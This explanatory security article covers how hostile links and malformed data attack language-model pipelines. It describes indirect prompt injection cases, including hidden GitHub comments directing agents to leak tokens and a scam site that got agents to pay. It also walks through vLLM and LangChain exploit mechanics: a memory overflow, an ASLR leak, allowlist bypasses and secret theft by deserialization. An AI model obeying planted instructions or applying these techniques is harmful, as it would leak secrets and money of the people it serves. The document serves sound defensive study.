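# Malicious links and malformed data in language-model pipelines

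## How links and malformed data move through a language-model pipeline

A language-model pipeline is a chain of programs in which each stage passes its output to the next and at least one stage is a language model, a program that reads text and generates text in response. Companies build these pipelines to summarize web pages, sort email, review code and fill databases. Stages before a given one are *upstream* of it, and stages after it are *downstream*. Web pages and files are upstream of the model, and *sinks* are downstream. Sinks are components that act on the data they receive, such as browsers, databases and command shells.

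Outsiders write much of what enters these chains. *Untrusted data* is any content that an outsider could have written or influenced, including anything the model outputs after reading such content. A hostile link or a badly formed record can enter at one stage and cause harm several stages later, in a program whose developers expected input only from their colleagues' software. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, criticize earlier surveys for treating the model as the endpoint of an attack, when it also passes on older kinds of attack to web software.

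### One record from page to database

Suppose a furniture retailer keeps a database of its suppliers' prices. An employee pastes in a link to a supplier's page about a desk lamp, and the pipeline automatically adds the lamp's price to the database.

A fetcher on one of the retailer's servers requests the page. The supplier's server returns the page and a set of headers, which are short lines of technical information that browsers never display. Andrews (2026) points out in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* that the fetching tool determines whether the headers travel any further.

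A decoder then turns the bytes it receives into text and pictures, losing information that matters later. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) put up a fake council page about bin collections containing six instructions to AI assistants, five of them hidden from human visitors. The text extractor dropped two, one in a code comment and one in an image's description. The other four reached the model as ordinary page text, just like the collection days. This was one person's small test, but the cause is general. An extractor keeps the words and ignores the styling, so white text on a white background comes out as ordinary text.

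Next, a program assembles the model's context, which is everything the model will read for the task. Here the context consists of the retailer's instructions, the lamp page and, for comparison, some prices that other suppliers quoted in confidence. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words).

The model generates a record with fields for the lamp's name, its price, a description and the web address of a picture. A parser reads this text and builds an object that other programs can use, a step called deserialization. Serialization is the reverse, turning an object into text or bytes.

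The record then reaches its sinks. The database stores it. A buyer's browser shows it on a dashboard and loads the picture. A nightly program compares prices and drafts orders. On Fridays, a second model reads the week's records and writes a summary for the managers. By then, a sentence from the lamp page may be in the company's own database, with nothing to show that it came from outside the company.

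### What a link does

A link names content to fetch, so whoever chooses the link chooses what enters the pipeline. Fetching the link also sends data to whoever receives the request, because a web address can hold a long string of text besides the server's name. The server can record all of that text, even if it replies with an error.

If somebody gets the model to add a picture to the dashboard whose address points to an outside server and contains a competitor's confidential price, the buyer's browser sends that price to the server when it loads the page, even if nobody clicks. Sending private data to an outsider is called *exfiltration*, and researchers have used links and images to exfiltrate data from Microsoft 365 Copilot in this way.

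The fetcher runs inside the retailer's network, so it can reach pages that cannot be reached from the public internet, such as an administration page with no password. An outsider who supplies a link to that page makes the fetcher send a request that the outsider could not send directly. This attack is called *server-side request forgery* (SSRF).

### Data that breaks its format

*Malformed data* is data whose structure breaks or misuses the format its receiver expects. It is not necessarily hostile, and its effect depends on which component receives it.

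A malformed file can break the program that decodes it. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a flaw in ggml, a library for running language models. When ggml read a corrupted model file, it could fail to set aside memory for a name in the file. Later code compared that name with others without checking that it existed. Such an error typically crashes the program. Worse memory errors can let an outsider run chosen commands on a machine over a network, which is called *remote code execution*. For example, a video link could make this possible in vLLM, a program that serves models.

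A parser can mistake data in structured text for code. LiteLLM, a gateway that offers one interface to many models, read conversation templates from models' configuration files and passed them unchecked to a template engine that can execute code. A hostile configuration file could therefore run commands on the server, according to Wang and colleagues, even if nothing in the file looked broken.

A record that gets through the decoder and the parser can still break a query or stop a job. If a program pastes the supplier name O'Brien straight into a database command, the apostrophe closes the quotation early, and the database treats the remaining letters as part of the command. An ordinary name like this causes an error message, but a carefully written one can make the database carry out an outsider's command, which is called *SQL injection*. A price field that reads "on request" could halt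 the nightly comparison for every supplier if the program accepts only numbers. Some people stall jobs on purpose. In a scan of archived web pages, Google (2026) found a site that tries to lure AI readers to a second page, which streams text without end.

### Instructions hidden in the data

The lamp page can be well formed and still be malicious. In *indirect prompt injection*, a model reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the assembly step, where applications combine the developer's instructions and other people's data in one natural-language context, with no reliable way to preserve the boundary between them.

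The software developer Simon Willison coined the older and broader term, *prompt injection*, by analogy with SQL injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the comparison misleading. A developer can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model offers no such separation. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The retailer's fetcher is also a confused deputy when an SSRF attack succeeds, because its place inside the network gives it authority. If nobody can reliably prevent the confusion, it makes sense to limit what the deputy can do.

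Anyone with an account on GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code, can file a bug report, and many projects let an AI agent with access to the project's credentials read the reports first. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found a July 2026 report to Google's Gemini CLI project that looked ordinary to a maintainer viewing it on the screen. The agent read the report's raw text, which included a comment that GitHub does not display. The comment contained instructions for the agent to copy an access token to a place where a later step could leak it.

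Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. The lamp pipeline meets all three because it has access to confidential prices, reads the supplier's page, and can send data out through the picture address. Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely, and is not reassured by filters advertised as catching 95 percent of attacks, because an attacker can keep rephrasing. Vendors seem to have drawn a similar lesson. Willison says they promptly fixed almost all of the reported cases, usually by blocking the outward communication.

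The three conditions cover only data theft. A pipeline that holds no secrets can still store a false price, delete a table or pay a fraudster.

### When later stages trust the model

*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, published by the nonprofit software security community OWASP, defines the problem as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs generated by large language models" before other components receive them. OWASP reasons that people who can influence a prompt can influence the output, so a system that passes the output along unchecked gives those people indirect access to the components that receive it.

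OWASP lists five consequences, two of which occur in browsers. In cross-site scripting, an attacker's script runs in another person's browser, with that person's access to the site. In cross-site request forgery, the browser sends a site a request that its user never intended. The other three affect servers: server-side request forgery, privilege escalation (gaining unauthorized rights) and remote code execution. The consequence depends mostly on where the model's output goes. In a shell it can run commands, in a database query it can cause SQL injection, and in a file path it can reach files outside the intended folder. OWASP's main remedy is to treat the model like any other user and check its output. It also recommends a strict *content security policy*, which limits the sites from which a web page may load resources. On the retailer's dashboard, such a policy could block the picture from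 the outside server.

The category fell from fifth place to tenth in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, though Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes that it now also covers programs that automatically fetch resources named in model output. OWASP (2026) based the new ranking partly on thousands of real incidents. Because the ranking is relative, the category could have fallen even if the number of cases held steady or grew.

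The best source for counts is the study by Wang and colleagues. They searched GitHub for popular, actively maintained projects related to language models and kept 567 after a manual check. They found 4,157 entries for these projects in two public vulnerability databases, on the bug-bounty site huntr, and in reports from four security companies. After they removed duplicates, irrelevant entries and anything older than ChatGPT, 597 remained. Two researchers labeled these by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The final set contains 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects.

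Of the 529 flaws, 24 (4.5 percent) arose because the software failed to validate model output. Eleven of these let an attacker run code or commands, five allowed database injection, four allowed tampering with files, three led to cross-site scripting and one led to server-side request forgery (SSRF). In a typical case, llama_index, a library that connects models to data, ran Python code written by the model without checking or isolating it. Ordinary software flaws were far more common, at 431. They include 23 cases of SSRF, compared with the one that involved model output, which suggests that attackers can usually give a fetcher a malicious link directly.

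The 4.5 percent is a share of disclosed flaws in popular open-source projects, not of attacks or harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies keep some flaws private and that new kinds of attack have no entries yet. The sample also excludes hosted products such as Copilot and the code that a company like the retailer writes to connect a model to its own database, where many of these mistakes probably occur. About two thirds of the final set (348 entries) came from huntr, so the figures partly reflect what bounty hunters choose to look for.

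### Hostile content already in circulation

Several organizations searched the public web for planted instructions in 2026 and found many, most of them crude. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,300 instructions on 11,700 pages. Site owners had placed most of them, often to keep AI crawlers away from their content or to feed the crawlers useless data. Only 13 were meant to extract data. Google also judged the attempts unsophisticated, but its count of malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Both searches began with lists of known phrases, so they would have missed attacks that used new wording.

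Models often don't obey the instructions planted in the pages they read. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that compliance peaked at 8 percent when the models received plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the page's structure was preserved, which fits with what Saxton's extractor removed. The user's request also affects compliance. Andrews placed instructions in the headers of test pages, and three Claude models ignored them by default but obeyed in 7 of 9 runs when the user had asked them to follow the site's directions.

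Some of the planted content is criminal. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a security company's report from July 2026, describes a fake documentation site with hidden text that presents a $3 license as the fix for a programming error. In Zscaler's sandbox, agents built on 4 of 26 models made the payment. The test favored the attacker because the agents had a payment tool and no spending limit. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so there is no sign that a real agent paid.

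Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for concealed text of any wording, rather than for known phrases. Among 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, they found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million. More than half targeted a project's own agents, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the project's setup. When the researchers replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. When they removed the invisible comments before the model read the text, none of the attacks succeeded.

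## A video link that could take over a model server: vLLM, 2026

vLLM is an open-source program that runs a language model on a company's own servers and answers requests from other software. On February 2, 2026, its developers disclosed a flaw that let an outsider run commands on such a server by sending it a link to a video. The flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is CVE-2026-22778, and it scores 9.8 out of 10 on the CVSS scale of severity. The score is so high because, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) sets out, an attacker can act over a network without an account and without anybody clicking on anything.

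The damage happens while ordinary software is preparing the video, before the model reads anything, so training the model to ignore hidden instructions would not prevent it.

### From the link to the decoder

Suppose the furniture retailer uses a model that accepts video, and the lamp page includes a product video. The pipeline sends vLLM a request containing the video's address. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes the next steps. vLLM downloads the file and passes the bytes to OpenCV, a library for processing images and video. OpenCV relies on FFmpeg, a bundled collection of decoders. If the video consists of JPEG 2000 images, FFmpeg runs its JPEG 2000 decoder, which contained the error. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* identifies this error as a separate vulnerability, CVE-2025-9951, so the most dangerous part of the vLLM flaw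 was in code that vLLM's developers had not written.

The decoder stores each picture as three grids of numbers, one for brightness and two for color. Each color grid is a quarter the size of the brightness grid, because people notice less detail in color. A JPEG 2000 file can specify which data belongs in which grid. The decoder followed that specification without checking that the data would fit, so a hostile file could make the decoder write the brightness data into the memory set aside for a color grid.

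OSV works through a frame 150 pixels wide and 64 pixels high, with one byte per number:

- The brightness data takes up 150 × 64 = 9,600 bytes.
- The color buffer holds 75 × 32 = 2,400 bytes.
- The remaining 9,600 − 2,400 = 7,200 bytes land beyond the end of the buffer.

For a frame of width W and height H, the overflow is W × H − (W/2 × H/2), or 0.75 × W × H bytes. Doubling both dimensions of the example would raise it to 28,800 bytes. The attacker chooses the frame size and therefore the length of the overflow.

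The extra bytes overwrite whatever the program stores next to the buffer. That can include a function pointer, which is the memory address of code the program will run later. An attacker can replace this address with that of a system function for running commands, and take over the server when the program next uses the pointer.

### The address in the error message

The attacker first has to know where that system function is. Operating systems make this difficult by loading parts of a program at random addresses, a defense called address space layout randomization (ASLR). A wrong guess usually crashes the program, and there are about 4 billion possibilities, according to OSV.

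An error message removed most of this protection. When a client sent vLLM an invalid image, the Python imaging library PIL produced an error containing the memory address of the object that held the file. vLLM returned this message to the client unchanged. The system function lies at a fairly predictable distance from that object, so a client who had read the message needed only about 8 guesses to find it. The message thus revealed about 29 of the 32 bits that ASLR had kept secret.

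This attacker sends requests straight to the server and reads its replies. The lamp supplier is in a weaker position because an error would go back to the retailer's own program, and the retailer has no reason to show it to a supplier. The supplier could still plant a hostile video, but unless the retailer's pipeline exposed its error messages somewhere, the supplier would face roughly the original 4 billion possibilities and would be more likely to crash the server than to take it over.

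### Which servers were open to attack

The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1, and only on servers that offered a video model. OX Security's evidence doesn't fully support its title, *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*. The security firm cites more than 3 million vLLM downloads a month, but one company can download the package many times, and many servers handle only text.

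vLLM does not ask clients for a key by default. An operator could require one, but the key did not close the route. According to vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, the server checks the key only for requests to addresses that begin with certain prefixes, such as /v1. Another address, /invocations, exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service and leads to the same functions with no check. An attacker could send the video request there.

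Version 0.14.1 fixed the video flaw but left /invocations unprotected. The guide still lists it as such, along with addresses that pause the server or change the model's weights. The guide recommends putting a reverse proxy in front of vLLM, a server that receives all outside requests and forwards only those for approved addresses.

Orca Security, a cloud security company, knew of no confirmed attacks when the flaw became public, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had not added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Orca expected attempts to follow quickly because the advisory contained enough detail to reproduce the attack. No public report of a successful attack seems to have appeared since, but that is only weak reassurance because attackers have targeted similar software. In August 2026, Arghire reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that hackers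 were stealing credentials through an SSRF flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects. The security company Wiz set up decoy servers and recorded attacks on LiteLLM and on servers that connect models to tools (eSecurity Planet, *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Some of those attackers stole credentials, and others used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

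### What a captured server exposes

An attacker who takes over vLLM can read whatever vLLM can read, which often includes keys for downloading restricted models or opening cloud storage. Operators commonly keep these keys in environment variables. Some operators spread a model over several machines with Ray, a system for running programs on clusters. In the multi-machine setup that vLLM's guide describes, the main server copies nearly all of its environment variables to every worker machine. Operators can list variables to exclude, but they have to know that the copying happens.

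The attacker can also read other people's requests. vLLM schedules requests from different clients together, and its developers say that it does not isolate customers who share a server process. In the retailer's case, the exposed requests would include other suppliers' confidential quotes.

An attacker who took over the server would control every answer it sent. The database and the nightly ordering program would still receive records in the usual format from the usual server, but with prices the attacker had chosen. A parser that checks the record's structure would accept any false price that was a number. The attacker could also insert image URLs that send data out through a buyer's browser. Nobody would find the cause by reading the supplier's page or the model's instructions, since neither would have changed.

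Updating vLLM does not remove an existing intruder. vLLM loads files from its cache folders without verifying them, and files in some formats can run code when loaded. An intruder could leave such a file behind and regain control after the update. Traffic between the machines in a vLLM cluster is also unencrypted by default, and the component that coordinates them accepts connections without authentication. Orca therefore tells operators who suspect a break-in to replace their credentials and inspect connected systems.

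### Malformed requests that stop the server

Other flaws in vLLM let a malformed request stop the server without giving the sender control of it. One involves JSON schemas, which describe in machine-readable form the fields a record must contain. Clients send a schema when they want the model's answer in a fixed form, as the retailer does for its price records. GitLab's *CVE-2025-48942* (2025) describes how an invalid schema shut down the whole server by causing an error the program didn't handle. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48942* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, links it to CVE-2025-48943, a flaw in which an invalid text pattern had the same effect.

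The schema flaw scores 6.5 because it doesn't let the sender read or change any data. The score describes one server and gives little indication of how many people depend on it. If ten departments share the server, one department's typing error can interrupt the work of all ten. A program that automatically resends failed requests could stop the server again as soon as somebody restarts it.

The retailer's own developers write its schema, so the lamp supplier could not easily exploit that flaw, but ordinary text on the lamp page could have been enough to exploit another. Models that accept pictures use special placeholder tokens to mark where a picture belongs in the text. *CVE-2026-44222*, from Croatia's computer emergency team, CERT.hr, explains that vLLM also accepted placeholders that somebody had typed as text. vLLM then looked for picture data that did not exist, and the worker process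 crashed. As in prompt injection, the program treated data as a control signal, but this flaw was in conventional code, where the developers could fix it.

A malformed tensor, or grid of numbers, can do more harm. vLLM can accept a prompt as embeddings, the numerical form in which a model processes text. To save space, a client may send a sparse tensor, which lists only the nonzero numbers and their positions. If a position lies outside the grid, vLLM writes the number outside the memory reserved for the grid when it expands the tensor. PyTorch, the library that handles the tensors, can check for this, but according to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164*, version 2.8.0 turned the check off by default. vLLM loaded clients' tensors without a check of its own. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8, because it could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on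 it remotely. As in the video decoder, the mistake was to let incoming data determine where the program wrote to memory.

The repair switched PyTorch's check on while vLLM loaded a tensor and then restored the earlier setting. But that setting applies to the whole process, and vLLM can load several parts of a request at once. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73557* describes how an invalid tensor could get past the check when loads overlapped, for example if one finished and turned the check off while another was still running. The flaw affected only servers whose operators had enabled embeddings as input.

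Some requests just use up the server's memory. In October 2026, *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reported that clients without a key could do this through Nemotron-VL, a family of models that read images. A sparse tensor of a few hundred bytes can also use up memory, because it can declare dimensions that would fill hundreds of gigabytes once vLLM expands it. vLLM now checks the declared size first and by default refuses anything over about 2 gigabytes.

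### Links into the internal network

A link can also do harm when nothing is wrong with the file behind it. vLLM's media downloader used to accept addresses inside the company's own network, which made server-side request forgery (SSRF) possible. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) explains that an attacker could map internal services by submitting many addresses and comparing the error messages and response times. In its main example, a forged request could give llm-d, a system that manages groups of vLLM servers, a false figure for a server's memory use. llm-d might then add or remove servers unnecessarily, or even shut down.

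This flaw scores 7.1. The attacker can make the server send requests but cannot run commands on it, so the harm depends on which internal services accept requests without a password.

Version 0.11.0 of vLLM gave operators an allowlist for media hosts, but it failed twice for nearly the same reason. Before downloading a file, vLLM extracted the host's name from the address and looked it up on the list. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) reports that the check and the download read the address with different software, which interpreted backslashes differently. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) traces this difference to two competing standards for web addresses. A carefully written address could therefore pass the check as an approved host but send the download to a different one.

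The developers changed the check to use the same parser as the download. However, vLLM had a second download function, for fetching several files at once, which used a third parser. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) describes how this parser also handled backslashes differently from the new check. An address can therefore be malformed data even when each program that reads it finds a valid host.

### Containing the damage

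Only updating vLLM fully fixes the video flaw. Version 0.14.1 removes memory addresses from error messages and uses a release of OpenCV with a corrected decoder, according to OX Security. Updating only the operating system's copy of FFmpeg would have left vLLM exposed, because OpenCV carries its own copy. Red Hat offered no workaround it considered practical. OX and Orca suggested that operators switch off video models until they could update.

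A single update does not last long, as the affected versions show.

| Input | Possible result | First affected version | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile video (CVE-2026-22778) | Remote code execution | 0.8.3 | 0.14.1 |
| Invalid schema (CVE-2025-48942) | Server stops | 0.8.0 | 0.9.0 |
| Typed-out placeholder (CVE-2026-44222) | Worker crashes | 0.6.1 | 0.20.0 |
| Malformed tensor (CVE-2025-62164) | Crash, perhaps remote code execution | 0.10.2 | 0.11.1 |
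| Malformed tensor during overlapping loads (CVE-2026-73557) | Invalid tensor gets past the check | 0.20.2rc0 | 0.26.0 |
| Request to a Nemotron-VL model (CVE-2026-116177) | Memory runs out | 0.10.2 | 0.25.0 |
| Internal address (CVE-2025-6242) | SSRF | 0.5.0 | 0.11.0 |
| Address that two parsers read differently (CVE-2026-24779) | SSRF despite the allowlist | All earlier versions | 0.14.1 |
| The same trick in the second download function (PYSEC-2026-3411) | SSRF despite the allowlist | 0.15.1 | 0.17.0 |

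Every version from 0.5.0 until 0.26.0 had at least one of these flaws. Several of them require a particular model or setting, so not every server was vulnerable. But if an operator installed 0.14.1 in February and hasn't updated since, someone could still crash the server by typing out placeholders.

Restricting media hosts would have given only limited protection against the hostile video. vLLM's guide for version 0.11.1 already described the allowlist and a setting that stops downloads from following redirects to other sites, but both were optional. The first way around the allowlist also worked in every version that had both the allowlist and the video flaw. In addition, an allowlist checks only where a file comes from, and the guide's sample list includes GitHub and Wikimedia's upload server, where members of the public can publish files. The retailer could use a much shorter list, perhaps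 only its own storage server, if an employee reviewed videos before copying them there, but a hostile video that passed the review would still be unsafe to decode.

A firewall that blocks vLLM from internal addresses is more reliable against SSRF than a check on the text of a link. It acts on the actual destination of the connection, so it does not matter if parsers read the link differently. According to OSV, however, vLLM has legitimate reasons to contact other machines in its cluster, and the system managing the cluster cannot easily distinguish those requests from ones caused by a user's link. Moving downloads to a separate machine with no access to the cluster would avoid this problem. Blocking internal addresses does not protect against a hostile video on a public website. Egress control, a rule enforced outside the model on which outbound requests the server may make, can make it harder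 for a captured server to send out stolen data.

Generic error messages are easy to add and worth having, because without the leaked address an attacker must again guess among roughly 4 billion possibilities. The overflow can still crash the server on the first attempt, though. A pipeline can add this protection itself by logging the full error privately and returning only a short notice to the client. Limits on file size help with exhausted memory but not with this overflow, since a frame of only 150 by 64 pixels can trigger it.

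None of these measures protects against undiscovered bugs in a decoder. Decoding each video in an isolated process would limit the damage, though vLLM's guide does not describe such a setup. The process would receive the downloaded bytes, have no network access or credentials, and return raw pixels. The main server would check that the number of pixels matched the expected dimensions before using them. If a hostile video took over the decoder, the attacker could falsify the pictures from that video, but the attacker already controlled their content. Each video would need a new process, because a compromised one could read and alter the next customer's video.

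The decoder needs its own user account and restrictions as well as its own process, because on Linux a process running under the same account as vLLM may be able to read vLLM's environment variables, including any keys stored there. It also needs memory and time limits, so that a file that expands enormously stops only its own job. The main drawback is the extra work of moving pixels between processes. One uncompressed high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up about 6 megabytes, and 32 frames take up about 200 megabytes. Moving that much data is a small load for a server that handles a few product videos a day, but a noticeable one for a busy video service.

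## Model output mistaken for a trusted object: LangChain, 2025

LangChain is an open-source framework for building applications on language models. These applications often save an object, such as a chat message or a model's settings, and load it later. On December 23, 2025, LangChain's developers disclosed that the loading function could treat ordinary data as one of the framework's own objects. An outsider who got a record resembling such an object into the saved data could steal keys and passwords from the program that loaded it.

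In this flaw, CVE-2025-68664, the model itself can write the harmful record, whereas the hostile video in the vLLM case did its damage before the model read anything. Singh and colleagues class this kind of mistake, deserializing untrusted data, as a form of improper output handling, which is on OWASP's list.

### A reserved key with no escape

LangChain saves its own objects as JSON, a text format in which a record is a set of values, each named by a key. It adds a reserved key, "lc", to each object it saves. When the loading function finds this key, it rebuilds an object instead of returning plain data.

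A program that reserves a mark in this way needs a rule for outside data that contains the same mark. Programs usually *escape* the mark, which means changing it when the data is saved so that the loading function can recognize it as data. A database needs the same precaution for the apostrophe in O'Brien. LangChain's saving functions did not escape the "lc" key in free-form records.

The flaw existed for two and a half years, according to Cyata (2025), the security company that found it. People who look for deserialization flaws tend to study the code that loads data, but this mistake was a missing line in the code that saves it. Cyata's researcher also started from the loading function and worked backward. LangChain received the report on December 4 through huntr, the bug-bounty site, and paid $4,000. Its previous bounties were at most $125.

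### From the lamp page to the log

Suppose the retailer built its pipeline with LangChain, and the supplier's lamp page contains hidden instructions. The model follows them and writes, along with the lamp's price, a small record that has the "lc" key and imitates a reference to a stored password.

The pipeline copies this record into the reply's metadata, the free-form fields LangChain attaches to each model reply for extra details. The reply is then saved in a log. That night another program loads the log to check for errors, and the loading function reaches the record, which looks like one of LangChain's own references.

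| Step | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The log saves the reply | The imitation goes into the file unchanged | The saving function puts the imitation in a wrapper that marks it as data |
| A later program loads the file | The loading function finds the "lc" key and looks up the password | The loading function removes the wrapper and returns the contents as data |
| The program receives | The retailer's real password | The imitation, which does nothing |

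An attacker gains nothing by adding a wrapper to the imitation, because the loading function returns the contents of any wrapper as plain data.

The imitation has to be copied into the metadata as a record. If it appears only within a sentence of the model's output, LangChain saves the sentence as text, and the old loading function returned text unchanged, as LangChain's source code shows. The attack therefore needs a step that parses the model's output and keeps its structure.

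LangChain's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), calls the metadata fields the most common route for an attack. But its demonstration starts with the imitation already in a record, so it does not show how easily a hostile page could get a model to write one.

An application may be vulnerable even if its developer never chose to load saved data. The advisory lists 12 vulnerable uses, and in several of them LangChain saves and reloads data internally, for example to stream events or remember a conversation. Cyata therefore advises developers not to rely on a quick review of their own code to rule out the flaw.

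### What the imitation could do

Programs often keep passwords and access keys in environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. LangChain's saved files contain a reference to each secret rather than the secret itself, and LangChain fills in the value when it loads the file. Before the fix, the loading function took these values from the environment by default, so it would replace an imitation reference to any variable with that variable's contents.

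The attacker still has to see the result. A person chatting with the application might see it if the application put the reloaded conversation back into the model's context. The lamp supplier never sees the retailer's replies, but Cyata also found a way for an attacker in that position to get the result.

The old loading function processed inner records before the outer records that contained them. If an attacker placed a reference to a secret inside a record describing an object, the secret would already be in the object's settings when LangChain created it. One class of object, which connects to Amazon's Bedrock model service, made a web request as soon as it was created. The record determined where the request went, and the request's headers could contain the secret, so the attacker only needed a server to receive it.

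This route works only if the retailer has installed LangChain's Amazon package, because the loading function must import the class from it. Egress control on the program that reads the logs would also block it. Operators can easily overlook that program because it doesn't call a model or open web pages.

The old code restricted which packages an object could come from. The advisory names three trusted packages, but the source code lists 14, including Amazon's. A team that relied on the advisory's list could have wrongly concluded that the Bedrock route was closed.

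Code execution required a further step. LangChain can build prompts from templates for Jinja2, a template engine that can run Python code when a program fills in a template. An imitation could create such a template when loaded, but the application would then have had to fill it in. Cyata found no way to run code through loading alone. The vLLM flaw gave an attacker control of the server much more directly.

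### The JavaScript version and the severity scores

The JavaScript version of LangChain had the same gap. Its flaw, CVE-2025-68665, became public on the same day. GCVE's *GHSA-R399-636X-V7F6* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that the JavaScript setting for reading secrets from the environment had no stated default but was on in practice. Data imitating a trusted object could create only objects from a list that the application supplied, which narrowed the attack somewhat. According to the entry, LangGraph, a related framework for agents, might also be affected when it saves and restores an agent's progress.

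| | Python (CVE-2025-68664) | JavaScript (CVE-2025-68665) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 | 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 of the core package |
| GitHub's severity score | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Second published score | 8.2 | 9.1 |

The version numbers are easy to confuse: 0.3.80 contains the fix in JavaScript but not in Python.

The scores differ because the raters answered the CVSS questions differently. For the Python version, GitHub and NIST, the US standards agency that maintains the National Vulnerability Database, differed only on scope, which is whether the harm reaches beyond the component that contains the flaw. GitHub answered yes and NIST answered no. Both answers are defensible, because LangChain leaks the key but the key may give access to an account somewhere else.

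For JavaScript, OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) gives GitHub's score, and CVELogic's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) lists both GitHub's score and the second rater's. The raters again disagreed about scope, and also about whether an attacker could alter data. GitHub rated that risk "none" and the other rater rated it "high", which was enough to reverse the order of the scores. A retailer deciding how quickly to update would learn more from checking which secrets the loading program holds and whether it can reach the internet than from the scores.

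### The repair and its limits

Besides the escaping, LangChain changed three defaults in the Python version. The loading function no longer reads secrets from the environment unless a developer turns that on. It checks each object's class against an allowlist, instead of mainly checking the package. It also refuses Jinja2 templates. The JavaScript version received the escaping and the new default for secrets. It also limits nesting to 50 levels, because a very deeply nested record could crash the program.

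The extra changes matter because escaping happens when a program saves a record, so a log written before the update may already contain an unwrapped imitation of an object. The new loading function would still treat the imitation as a real object, but it would not fetch a secret from the environment and could create only the classes on the allowlist.

An allowlist restricts which classes can be loaded but does not check the settings inside an object. LangChain's current documentation, *load*, gives the example of a saved model connection whose server address belongs to an attacker. If the allowlist includes that class, LangChain rebuilds the connection with that address and the application sends its requests to the attacker. LangChain considers this expected behavior and tells developers to treat saved objects as "executable configuration". It also says that even the default allowlist is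 unsafe for untrusted data. Developers who must load such data should allow only chat messages or list the exact classes they need.

In May 2026, LangChain disclosed a follow-up flaw, CVE-2026-44843. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) reports that some of the framework's older functions still loaded data with the broadest allowlist. A faulty check for secret references also left some imitations unescaped. An attacker could plant forged messages in a saved conversation, including system messages, which normally contain the developer's own instructions. Teams that had not updated since December were vulnerable. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fixed the flaw, and LangChain began retiring three of the older functions.

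### What a schema guarantees

Structured output, in which the model's reply has to match a schema, would not prevent all of this. A program can enforce the schema by checking the finished reply (*schema validation*) or by restricting the model's output as it is generated (*constrained decoding*).

*Constrained decoding* works on one token at a time. The provider turns the schema into a grammar, and at each step the grammar determines which tokens may come next. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the rule. If the model assigns probability p(v) to token v, the new probability is

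q(v) = p(v) / Z for a permitted token, and 0 for any other,

where Z is the sum of the permitted tokens' original probabilities.

Suppose the lamp page reads "price on request", but the schema requires a number. The model might assign 90 percent probability to a quotation mark, which would begin that phrase, 6 percent to the digit 4 and 4 percent to the digit 5. The grammar rules out the quotation mark, so Z is 0.10, and the probabilities become 60 percent for the 4 and 40 percent for the 5. The record will contain a valid price that the supplier never quoted. The retailer can avoid this particular error by allowing the field to be empty.

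A strict schema, in which every field has a fixed name and a simple type, would have helped against the LangChain flaw because no field could hold the imitation of a trusted object. According to OSV's entry on the follow-up flaw, applications that reduce incoming data to a fixed schema are unlikely to be vulnerable. But the imitation is valid JSON, so a schema with a free-form metadata field would let it through. A schema for the model's reply also doesn't cover metadata that other software adds later.

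Structured-output modes don't always produce output in the required form. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that each supported only part of the JSON Schema standard. For company financial filings, with a schema of 369 fields, none of the output was valid. Those tests date from February, and newer models may handle large schemas better. A malformed schema can also crash the server, as happened with vLLM.

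### Valid records with wrong values

Models now match ordinary schemas nearly every time, but they get the values right much less often. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the reply with a checked answer. On 5,000 text records, the best model got 83 percent of the values right. GPT-5.4 matched the schema in 99.97 percent of cases but got every value right in about 49 percent. In one record from a meeting transcript, a model changed a target market of "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35", an error no schema check would catch.

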